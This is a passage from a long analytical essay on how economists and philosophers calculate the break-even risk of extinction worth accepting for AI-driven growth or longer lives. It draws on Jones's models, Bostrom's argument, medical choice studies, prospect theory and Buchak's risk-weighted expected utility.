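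- never adopting: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- adopting, if it goes well: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7
- break-even risk: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Even infinite consumption, which removes the shortfall, can only raise the total to 350, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Ordinary growth would have removed much of the shortfall anyway. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, Jones says that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", where a singularity is the point at which consumption becomes infinite.

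With γ at or below 1, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he focuses on higher values of γ. In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger raised a similar problem for Bernoulli's logarithmic curve. If the prizes in the St Petersburg game rise fast enough, the game still has infinite expected utility.

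However, Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. If AI invents goods of comparable importance, the best life that money can buy may be much better than 7 on this scale, and the low break-even risks would be underestimates.

The results also depend on the value of a year of life, though less than on γ. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) keeps the $10 million but puts average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about four and a half times consumption. Putting this value into the 2023 formula raises the break-even risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 6.3% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 2.4% with γ = 3.

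### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate affects the break-even risk much more than infinite wealth does. With γ = 2, it raises the break-even risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%. Life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so people can weigh one directly against the other, at least in a model that treats a shared risk of death like many separate risks. People have to convert wealth into utility before they can compare it with a death, and if utility has a ceiling, even a large gain in wealth may add little.

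Most of the 29% comes from longer life alone. At a 1% discount rate, a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years if the death rate is 1%, and 1/0.015, or about 67, if the death rate is 0.5%. If the death rate halves in this way and consumption doesn't change, the break-even risk is 25%. This is why the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close once the death rate halves.

Counting longer lives also brings Jones's results much closer to Bostrom's. If a successful AI gave people 1,400 years instead of 200, the break-even risk for γ = 2 would be about 50%. So a person can be very cautious about gambling for money and still accept a large risk of extinction for a longer life. These high figures depend on Jones's assumption that extra years, unlike extra consumption, do not count for less and less, apart from discounting. Adding Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 for life-years would lower the break-even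 risk for a halved death rate from 25% to about 19%, and a steeper curve would lower it further.

The second model changed before it appeared in a journal. According to Houlden, the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), discounts a person's own later years at one rate and the welfare of later generations at another. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the journal paper's break-even risks as 33% with logarithmic utility and "2% or less" with γ of 2 or 3. He gives 25% for a halving of mortality, even with γ = 3. The 4.9% for γ = 2 therefore comes from the earlier version and is higher than the published figure, while the result for longer lives has hardly changed.

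### Rich and poor

If extra wealth counts for less as people get richer, the poor have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk for it. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2 and a 1% danger for each year of use, people at today's average US consumption should stop using the AI when they are 57% richer, after a total risk of 4%. People who start with half as much should continue to the same level of consumption, which takes about eleven and a half years and brings a total risk of 11%. People who start with twice the US average should never switch the AI on.

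This conflict would be hard to settle because everyone faces the same catastrophe. Different attitudes to risk could also divide people. In the SIEPR article, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so be more willing to take these gambles.

However, the formula is unreliable for the very poor. With γ = 2, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than one-seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't regard their lives as worse than death. Jones mentions an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that a year of life can't be worth less than a year's consumption, because people would give up everything they consume to be alive to consume it. The direction of the difference between rich and poor is still plausible, but a curve fitted to the average American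 is little help in estimating its size across the world.

Economists can also estimate the curvature γ by comparing rich and poor people, because a higher γ makes the value of life rise faster with income. Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, pointed out that the available estimates don't fit Jones's preferred values. In those studies, a 10% rise in income increases what people will pay for a given reduction in risk by roughly 5% to 10%, which implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. With γ = 2, doubling the average American's consumption would more than quadruple what they would pay, while the estimates suggest an increase of 40% to 100%.

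This is a serious problem for the low break-even risks. With γ at 0.8 or below, the utility from 10% annual growth rises at least as fast as Jones's second model discounts it, so endless growth has infinite value and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. That is hard to believe, and it is as much a reason to distrust the formula as to accept the risk. The estimates come from today's incomes, whereas a century of 10% growth would make everyone more than 10,000 times richer. Utility might rise fairly steadily over present incomes and level off at much higher ones. Such a curve would fit both the estimates and Jones's caution, but the break-even risk would then depend on where the curve levels off, which is unknown because nobody has yet had an income that high.

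## Why do people turn down gambles with a better average?

An economist can fit a utility curve to almost any refusal, but the curve doesn't explain why the person refused. Some of the best evidence about people's reasons comes from medicine, where patients actually have to weigh a risk of dying now against the chance of living longer.

### Surgery or radiation

In the 1970s, patients with operable lung cancer could choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years and a longer life on average, but it carried an immediate risk of death. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed some of these patients and found them quite averse to that immediate risk. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, radiation appeared to be the better treatment for several of them.

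The researchers measured those attitudes with an imaginary lottery that carried an even chance of immediate death. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, doubted that the answers reflected only how much patients valued extra years. Patients who believe suicide is wrong may reject any 50% chance of immediate death, and so look more cautious than another method would suggest. Others may think of death during an operation as quick and dignified, but they can't express that view when asked only about years. Bursztajn and Hamm also wondered whether patients would take more risk if the bad outcome were death in a week. Most utility curves give a week almost no value, so this change should hardly matter. If it did, the word "immediately" would be affecting the answers.

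Patients' willingness to take a risk also depends on what they expect to happen otherwise. According to *Risk acceptance and risk aversion*, a study of patients' views on lung surgery, patients dislike surgery, especially if it could leave them disabled for life. Yet they will accept extremely high risks of dying from it if the diagnosis of progressive cancer is certain and no other cure exists. They become more reluctant if they doubt the diagnosis or believe that something else, such as prayer, might cure them.

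This resembles Bostrom's heart patient, and it suggests another reason people reject his comparison. Some may tolerate as much risk as he does but disagree with the diagnosis, perhaps because they expect ordinary medicine to improve or don't think of ageing as a disease.

### The same numbers in different words

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. One version of the question gave these figures:

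| Alive out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Other people read the same figures as deaths, with 10 patients dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of the 247 people who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The difference was at least as large for experienced physicians and for business students who knew statistics as it was for patients.

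If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the choice for at least 26% of people. Up to 74% may have had a preference that didn't depend on the wording. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust some refusals of surgery, but it doesn't show which wording misled people.

Someone who particularly wants the next two or three years, perhaps to see a child finish school, could also reasonably choose radiation under either wording. If we join the numbers in the table with straight lines, patients live an average of about 2.8 of the first five years with surgery and 2.9 with radiation. The advantage of surgery comes later, because more surgery patients are still alive then.

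People also found surgery more attractive when they saw life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at various times. So telling people the average makes them more likely to choose the option with the better average. Bostrom states his argument in terms of life expectancy, and some people it persuades might refuse the same gamble if they first heard it as a given chance that everyone dies this year.

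### How researchers measure the value of a longer life

Health economists compare treatments in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are, so they need to know how the value of life grows with its length. The simplest QALY model treats 20 years in a given state of health as worth twice as much as 10.

One way to test for risk aversion is to ask people for their certainty equivalent, the number of guaranteed years of life they consider exactly as good as a gamble. In *What Are My Chances Doctor?*, O'Brien (1986) describes a treatment with an even chance of 50 more years or immediate death. The average is 25 years, but a risk-averse patient might consider 15 guaranteed years just as good.

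O'Brien, drawing on work by Gafni and Torrance, attributes such caution to a mix of diminishing marginal utility, impatience and dislike of the gamble itself. Fitting a power curve to the patient's answer gives a curvature over life-years of about 0.42, but that number would be misleading if the patient valued every year equally and hated gambling with their life.

In a time trade-off question, which involves no gamble, people say how many years in perfect health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. Someone might say that 5 healthy years are as good as 10 years with severe pain. If every year counts equally, a year in pain is worth half a healthy year. But if the value of life grows with the 0.65th power of its length, the pain state is worth 0.5^0.65, or 64% of perfect health. A Spanish team including Pinto Prades compared several such curves and found that the best exponent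 was 0.65, which corresponds to γ = 0.35, Bostrom's high case.

In the 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, hospital patients aged 80 and over also answered a time trade-off question. Their answers show how highly they valued their remaining time, but not what chance of death they would accept in exchange for more.

A third method keeps the gambles but cancels out people's attitudes to the odds. For example, a person might be indifferent between these two coin flips:

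- heads brings 20 years and tails brings 10
- heads brings 25 years and tails brings 8.

The person finds the two coins equally good, so the second coin's five extra years on heads (25 instead of 20) must make up for the two it loses on tails. The researcher then raises the first coin's heads prize to 25 years and asks what the second coin's heads prize must be for the two to be equally good again. If the answer is 32, going from 25 to 32 years adds as much utility as going from 20 to 25, since each step makes up for the same loss at the same odds. This holds even if the person gives tails far more weight than one half. The later step takes seven years to add the utility that the earlier one added in five, so later years must add less utility on average.

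Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), in *The Validity of QALYs under Nonexpected Utility*, found that each extra year of life adds less utility than the one before, using tests that don't assume people follow expected utility theory. So at least part of people's caution about gambling with length of life comes from how they value the years. Some of that could be impatience, since later years are also further away. If so, Bostrom counts impatience twice when he applies this diminishing utility to discounted years, and his break-even risks are too low.

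### Losses and small chances

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which describes how people choose without claiming that they choose well. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. They tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks to avoid losses, except when the chance of winning or losing is small.

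*Loss aversion* means that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. If losing a dollar counts twice as much as gaining one, a person will accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win more than $200. The same rule can explain the refusal in the first section. A person who risks 40 certain years for a chance at 100 stands to gain 60 years or lose 40. Losing 40 years counts as much as gaining 80, so the person refuses unless the gamble offers at least 80 extra years, or 120 in all.

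*Overweighting small probabilities* means treating an unlikely outcome as if it were more likely than it is. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and can accept a 1% chance of immediate death in exchange for a 99% chance of living 41 years. The gamble's average is 0.99 × 41, or about 40.6 years. But if the person treats the 1% chance as 4%, they value the gamble at 0.96 × 41, or about 39.4 years, and refuse it even if they are not loss averse.

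Overweighting unlikely outcomes can also make people bolder. Faced with a 95% risk of death and a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life, people who do this exaggerate the chance of winning. According to *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, some lung-cancer patients will similarly take a risk for a small chance of lasting survival or a cure, and researchers have begun to count such "hope" as part of a therapy's value. Prospect theory therefore doesn't predict that people will always refuse dangerous gambles for a longer life.

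In the original 1979 experiments, only 64 to 141 people answered each question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts of money. In the combined sample, 16 of the 17 questions gave the expected result. Within single countries, 247 of 304 possible effects (81%) appeared, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

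This is strong evidence for the general pattern of choices about money, though the participants were fairly young (median age 29) and two-thirds had been to university. Ruggeri and colleagues also mention another large replication in which no one showed all nine of the supposedly irrational behaviours tested, so prospect theory may describe groups better than it describes individuals.

The replication tested six effects, including the overweighting of small probabilities but not loss aversion. Psychologists still disagree about how general loss aversion is. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found they could make it appear, disappear or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses they offered. In 2018, David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence did not support a general tendency for losses to matter more than gains. Others replied that the effect is real but varies with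 the person and the situation. A fixed ratio of two is therefore only a rough guide, even for money.

### Why curvature can't explain small refusals

Many people would turn down a coin flip that either loses them $100 or wins them $110. If they would refuse it however rich or poor they were, we can't plausibly explain their choice by saying that each extra dollar is worth slightly less to them than the last. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation would have absurd consequences.

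Refusing means that the $110 they could win is worth no more to them than the $100 they could lose. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for each $210 range above it. Someone who becomes $21,000 richer passes through 100 of these ranges, and by then an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start.

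The value of all possible winnings is therefore limited. Measured in dollars at today's value, it can't exceed

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310.

Each dollar lost hurts more than the one before, and losing $1,680 outweighs a gain worth 2,310 of today's dollars, the upper limit on what any gain can be worth to this person. So they must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any amount, even a trillion dollars. Rabin's more exact calculation shows that the same is true of a $1,000 loss.

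Hardly anyone would refuse that trillion-dollar bet. So people who turn down the small one must either have some other reason or accept it at some levels of wealth. Loss aversion is one possible reason. If losses count twice as much as gains, a person needs a possible gain of $200 to risk losing $100, and $3,360 to risk losing $1,680, which is cautious but not absurd.

Rabin's result also shows why economists can't simply infer the curvature of a person's utility function from a laboratory bet. If someone with $50,000 turns down a coin flip that would win $110 or lose $100, the refusal implies a curvature over wealth of about 45, far above the value of 2 usually used for consumption.

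The same reasoning applies to years of life. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing one year or gaining 1.1, however many years they had left. Then all the years any technology could add are together worth at most 23.1 of the years near the end of their present lifespan, while the 40 years they could lose are worth at least 108. Their break-even risk for immortality is therefore at most 23.1/(23.1 + 108), or about 18%. Few people would expect a mild dislike of one-year bets to determine how much risk they should take for an endless life, and they would be right to question the assumed utility curve before accepting this limit.

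### From a few decades to 1,400 years

O'Brien's patient thought 15 sure years as good as an even chance of 50, but we can infer little from that one answer about how the patient would value much longer lives. A power curve with γ = 0.42 fits the answer exactly, and so does a curve with a ceiling, of the kind in the previous section, with κ = 0.036. Yet for Bostrom's choice between 40 years and 1,400, the power curve gives a break-even risk of 87% and the curve with a ceiling gives 24%. More questions about gambles over 20 or 50 years could help researchers choose between curves at those lengths, but not at 200 years or more.

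Loss aversion gives equally unstable results. If lost years count double, the 40 years at risk count as 80 against a gain of 1,360, and the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. But at a 3% discount rate, the same rule lowers it from 44% to 28%. Both calculations assume that a ratio found for modest sums of money also applies to death. Tversky and Kahneman warned that their account of how people value gains and losses might not apply to "ruinous losses", of which death is the clearest example.

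People's choices also depend on their reference point. Someone who thinks of 40 more years as already theirs will see launching superintelligence as a risk to those years. Someone who thinks of ageing as a fatal illness, as Bostrom's surgery comparison encourages, may see death within a few decades as the loss and the launch as a chance to escape it. Prospect theory predicts that the second person will take more risk, even if they agree on every number.

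### Mistake or preference?

Some refusals are plainly mistakes, because the people who make them would agree that they chose wrongly. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750.

Each answer seems reasonable alone, and 73% of people gave both. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When other people saw the totals, all of them chose the better pair. Those who had chosen the worse pair were very surprised to learn that they had.

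It is much harder to call a refusal a mistake when the person stands by it after seeing the choice described in several ways. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered a better chance of survival but would take away their normal voice, while radiation would largely preserve it. About 20% would have chosen radiation. They were giving up some expected length of life to keep a voice they cared about, and going over the survival figures with them again would not have revealed an error in their reasoning.

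Refusing a gamble because of the risk itself is a less clear case, because the person may not gain anything as definite as a voice. But they may want time to finish what they have started, or value knowing that they will probably be alive next year. O'Brien notes that a doctor who chooses whatever maximizes life expectancy may not be choosing what is best for the patient. A patient who understands the odds, and gives the same answer whether they hear about survival or deaths, is at least not making the most common mistake.

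Some people probably refuse the coin flip between 100 years of life and immediate death because of how it is described, and others because of what they prefer. Someone who refuses a gamble with a 1% risk of death but accepts it when it is described as a 99% chance of survival should reconsider. But if someone refuses an even chance under every description, and says 40 good years are too much to risk, they may simply prefer the 40 years. That explanation is less plausible for someone who demands zero risk, because they accept small risks of death every day for much less than 60 extra years of life.

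## Can it be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight?

Under standard decision theory, someone who values every year of life equally can't rationally choose 40 certain years over the coin flip for 100. Wakker (2001) explains in *Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures* that expected utility theory models people's attitudes to risk entirely in terms of utility.

The standard theory has a mathematical argument behind it. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they were maximizing expected utility if their preferences among gambles meet four conditions, called axioms:

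- *Completeness.* For any two gambles, they prefer one or are indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Continuity.* If they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which one they prefer.

Most of the argument about risk aversion concerns independence. Under this principle, someone who prefers 40 certain years to the coin flip should also prefer a 10% chance of the 40 years to a 10% chance of flipping the coin, as long as the other 90% brings the same result in both cases.

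In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for people who have to judge the probabilities themselves. In place of independence, he used what he called the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with a story, retold in Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle*, about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. If he would buy it whichever party won, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in an article also called *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage meant this only as an informal motivation for one of his formal axioms. Under that axiom, circumstances in which two options have the same result should make no difference to the choice between them.

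### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people break this rule. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) presents them as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
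| First choice: gamble | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of a million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: 10% chance of five million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People often take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. Their reasons sound sensible. In the first choice, they don't want to give up a certain million if there is even a 1% chance of leaving with nothing. In the second, they will probably win nothing either way, so they may as well try for the bigger prize.

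But in each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option someone picks. If we ignore them, both choices are between a million on each of eleven tickets and five million on ten of them with nothing on the eleventh. Under the sure-thing principle, someone who plays safe in the first choice should also play safe in the second.

Diminishing marginal utility can't explain the pattern. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the certain $1 million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Choosing the 10% chance of $5 million implies the opposite, so no utility curve is consistent with both choices.

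Buchak (2017) describes some of the evidence about why people choose this way in *Replies to Commentators*. In two experiments from 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon found that about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices. When he showed them a written argument for each side, 80% in one experiment and 50% in the other thought the argument for the Allais choices was more logical. Adam Oliver (2003) used health outcomes instead of money, and 14 of his 38 subjects made the equivalent choices. The pattern is therefore common, though most subjects in these studies did not show it.

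Seven of Oliver's subjects explained both of their choices. Two gave the kind of reason Buchak defends, that the worse results matter more. Two seemed to be judging losses from a shifting reference point. The philosopher James Joyce prefers this explanation, and he and Buchak both consider such reasoning irrational. The other three mixed the two kinds of reasoning. Seven people are too few to settle which explanation is more common.

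Even a very common pattern of choices might be a mistake. Ahmed, reviewing Buchak's book in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that Savage's axioms can serve either as descriptions of how people choose or as recommendations. People's preferences probably aren't always transitive, for instance, but transitivity may still be a good standard. Buchak answers that people tend to stand by their Allais choices after hearing the argument against them, but not by intransitive preferences. This makes it less likely that the Allais choices are simple slips, though people can also persist in following a bad principle.

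Defenders of expected utility have another reply, which Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa in 1968. Someone who gives up a certain million and wins nothing may bitterly regret it, so "nothing" is a worse outcome in the first choice than in the second. If we count the regret as part of the outcome, the Allais choices can maximize expected utility. Regret may explain how many people choose between sums of money, but it is a poor explanation for refusing a gamble that risks immediate death, because anyone who loses dies and can't regret the choice.

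### Buchak's risk function

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory leaves something out. People have to judge how much they value each outcome and how likely it is. They also have to decide how much of a secure minimum to give up for a chance of something better, and two people who agree about the values and the probabilities may still disagree about that. She represents this attitude with a risk function, r, which turns the probability p of the better outcome into the weight it gets. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble with two outcomes is

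u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r(p) is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's usual example, a risk-averse person has r(p) = p², so an even chance gets a weight of one quarter, and a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth 25. This person believes that heads and tails are equally likely but cares more about what happens if they lose.

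People with the risk function r(p) = p² value a gamble as if they had to play it twice and keep the worse result. If the chance of success is p, then p² is the chance of succeeding both times.

When there are more than two outcomes, we start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. One of Buchak's examples pays $1 with a probability of one half, and $2 or $4 with a probability of one quarter each. If utility is simply the number of dollars, r(p) = p² gives

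1 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 2 = 1.375,

compared with an average of 2.

The same method reproduces the Allais choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million:

- the certain million scores 1
- the gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- the 10% chance of five million scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02
- the 11% chance of a million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.

So this person takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. A single ticket that raises a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the probability's weight, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by a ticket that raises it from 10% to 11%.

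Pettigrew gives a simpler case, in which every unit of some good, such as a healthy year of life, adds the same utility. He expects most people to agree that someone may choose 30 units for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble scores 25, so taking the 30 is the right choice. The moderately risk-averse chooser in his birdwatching example, whose risk function is p^1.5, would score the gamble at about 35 and take it. A person would refuse it only if their exponent were above about 1.74.

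An exponent of 2 is quite cautious for everyday bets. Someone who values each dollar equally would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, but would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,001. They therefore avoid the absurd conclusion Rabin drew from curved utility, that no prize could justify an even chance of losing $1,000.

Pettigrew himself has defended expected utility. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), he shows that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, if the utility of an outcome may depend on the gamble it belongs to. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that this is consistent but thinks the resulting utilities make little sense. In her example, a gamble has outcomes worth 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. For someone with r(p) = p², Pettigrew's method changes these values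 to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each original value first should make no difference, but it gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which ranks the outcomes in a different order.

Expected utility theory can still represent choices with Pettigrew's utilities, because they give the right score for the gamble as a whole. But they no longer measure how good each outcome is. If the theory works only in this way, refusing the coin flip does not show that later years are worth less to the person who refuses.

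### Forty years against 1,400 again

For a person with r(p) = p² who values every year equally, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone is worth (1 − x)² × 1,400 years. The break-even risk for Bostrom's choice is therefore

(1 − x)² = 40/1,400, so x = 83%.

A square-root utility curve (γ = 0.5) gives the same figure. When losing means death with a utility of zero, the risk function p^k always gives the same break-even risk as a power curve with γ = 1 − 1/k. The table shows some matching pairs. Its last column treats Bostrom's discounted averages of 18.2 and 32.6 years as fixed amounts.

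| Risk function | Matching curvature over life-years | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 97% | 44% |
| p^1.5 | 0.33 | 91% | 32% |
| p² | 0.5 | 83% | 25% |
| p³ | 0.67 | 69% | 18% |

This means we can't tell which kind of risk aversion people have by asking how much risk of death they would accept for a longer life. We could tell by offering a coin flip in which neither outcome is death, such as 60 years of life for heads and 20 for tails. Someone with square-root utility would find this flip as good as about 37 certain years, while someone with r(p) = p² would find it as good as 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30. If the alternative were 35 certain years, the person with square-root utility would flip the coin and the other would take the 35 years.

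Some people may both get less utility from later years and give bad outcomes extra weight. Bleichrodt and Pinto's evidence suggests that later years do add less utility. A person with square-root utility and r(p) = p² would rather have seven years for certain than an even chance of 100. That is very cautious, yet their break-even risk for 1,400 years is 59%.

Buchak doesn't think every risk function is reasonable. According to Mogensen, she suggests that people may care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but that this is close to the limit. A 50% chance of the better outcome then gets a weight of one sixth. For someone who counts all years equally, 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40, so any weight above 1/35 is enough to justify a 50% risk of death. Such a person should accept the risk even if they are as cautious as Buchak considers reasonable.

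Giving bad outcomes extra weight is not enough by itself to outweigh a very large prize, but it matters more when the prize is moderate. At a 3% discount rate, a risk function of about p^2.6, which matches Buchak's limit, lowers the break-even risk from 44% to 20%.

### Refusing a safety test

Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight may have reason to avoid useful information. For example, suppose a woman with r(p) = p² values every year equally and has 40 certain years left. A new drug would either give her 100 years or kill her at once. A free test has a 20% chance of showing that her risk of death is 30% and an 80% chance of showing that it is 90%. Without the test, her risk is 78% and she would refuse the drug.

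After a good result she would score the drug at 0.7² × 100 = 49 years and take it. After a bad result she would keep her 40 years. Before the test, this plan gives her a 6% chance of death, an 80% chance of 40 years and a 14% chance of 100, which she scores at

0.94² × 40 + 0.14² × 60 = 36.5 years.

That is less than 40, so she would rather not take the test. Someone who went by the average would value the plan at 46 years and take it.

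Buchak accepts that cases like this can arise. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she shows that the risk that new evidence will mislead can outweigh the benefit of gathering it. Here the misleading evidence would be a good test result for a drug that then killed the patient.

If the clinic offered the woman $1,000 to take the test, she would turn that down too. Yet she could have taken the test and the money, then refused the drug, and had 40 years and $1,000. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) objects that preferences like hers can lead people to choose a plan that is worse than an available alternative, whatever happens.

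Buchak replies that it depends on how people make choices over time. A naive chooser does what seems best at each moment without considering what they will do later, and Buchak agrees that this can be irrational. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and treats them as fixed, much like another person's. If the woman is sophisticated, she knows that she would take the drug after a good result, so she does not have the option of taking the money and refusing the drug. A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it, so if the woman is resolute, she can take the test and the $1,000 and refuse the drug whatever the result.

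Buchak concedes that her theory can't be combined with both sophisticated choice and the view that people must be rational over time as well as at each moment. She thinks those two ideas fit badly together anyway, because sophisticated choosers treat their future selves almost as strangers.

Her reply protects a resolute person from Briggs's objection only if that person can refuse a drug they would by then prefer to take. The reply also doesn't make the test useful, since the woman would ignore a good result. For public decisions, that is a more serious problem than the loss of $1,000. A planner with the woman's attitude might oppose safety research on a dangerous technology, for fear that an encouraging result would lead to its use.

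Joyce raised a related problem involving two bookmakers, which Buchak discusses. A bet pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance happens. One bookmaker sells the bet for 10 cents, and another will buy the same bet for 50 cents. Jacob, who has r(p) = p² and values each extra dollar equally, thinks the bet is worth 0.3² = 9 cents, so he won't buy it. Selling it would give him a 70% chance of paying nothing, which he weights at 0.7² = 0.49, so he would want at least 51 cents. If he considers each offer separately, he refuses both and misses a certain profit of 40 cents.

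Buchak answers that if Jacob knows about both offers, he will consider them together and accept them. If he doesn't know the second offer is coming, he misses the profit through ignorance. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, and Jacob never has to accept a certain loss. But it also means he can't judge what a gamble is worth without knowing what other gambles he holds or expects. Buchak grants Briggs's point that this makes decisions harder to simplify.

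In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue that expected utility theory rules out too many reasonable preferences, but that no existing alternative, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately.

### Is any outcome really certain?

A person who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money, so even the certain million in the Allais choices is a gamble over how their life will go. This makes no difference under expected utility theory, which lets us replace a gamble inside a gamble with its average utility. But Buchak's formula gives the right answer only when we apply it to final outcomes.

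The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. Buchak summarises their results on a scale where the first million improves a life by 1 on average. If the standard deviation around that average is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form p^k produces the Allais choices. At 0.2, someone with r(p) = p² scores the certain million at 0.89 and the gamble at 0.90, so they now prefer the gamble. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows the Allais choices for exponents between 2.05 and 2.9, but it requires the person to be almost completely sure that their life would turn out better with the million than without it.

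Buchak replies, first, that the bell curve is the wrong shape, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. If the curves are lopsided and five million is only 1.3 times as good as one million, r(p) = p² produces the Allais choices for a spread of up to 0.17. Second, she says that people who answer the question take the prizes at face value, as they should in a thought experiment, and that their reasoning is sound for outcomes that really are certain. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that both replies have technical and philosophical problems.

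Taking the prizes at face value is the more convincing defence, because the lopsided curves depend on numbers nobody has measured. But that defence supports giving bad outcomes extra weight mainly when some outcome is certain, which is rarely the case in real choices.

Refusing the launch is also a gamble, because Bostrom's 40 years are an average over people who will die at very different times. For someone with r(p) = p², an uncertain lifespan is worth the average of the shorter of two lifespans drawn at random. If the mortality hazard is constant, this halves both of Bostrom's averages, from 40 to 20 years and from 1,400 to 700, so the break-even risk remains 83%. If everyone had exactly 40 years left without a launch, the break-even risk would be 76%.

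The objection makes much more difference with a 3% discount rate. Applying the risk function to whole lifespans changes the break-even risk from the table's 25% to 37% if the hazard is constant, or to 14% if everyone has exactly 40 years left. The break-even risk is higher with a constant hazard because people whose remaining life is uncertain have less security to lose.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, extends the criticism by arguing that Buchak's theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory if people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices. This is most plausible for small risks, which tend to even out over a lifetime, and much less plausible for a gamble that could kill everyone at once.

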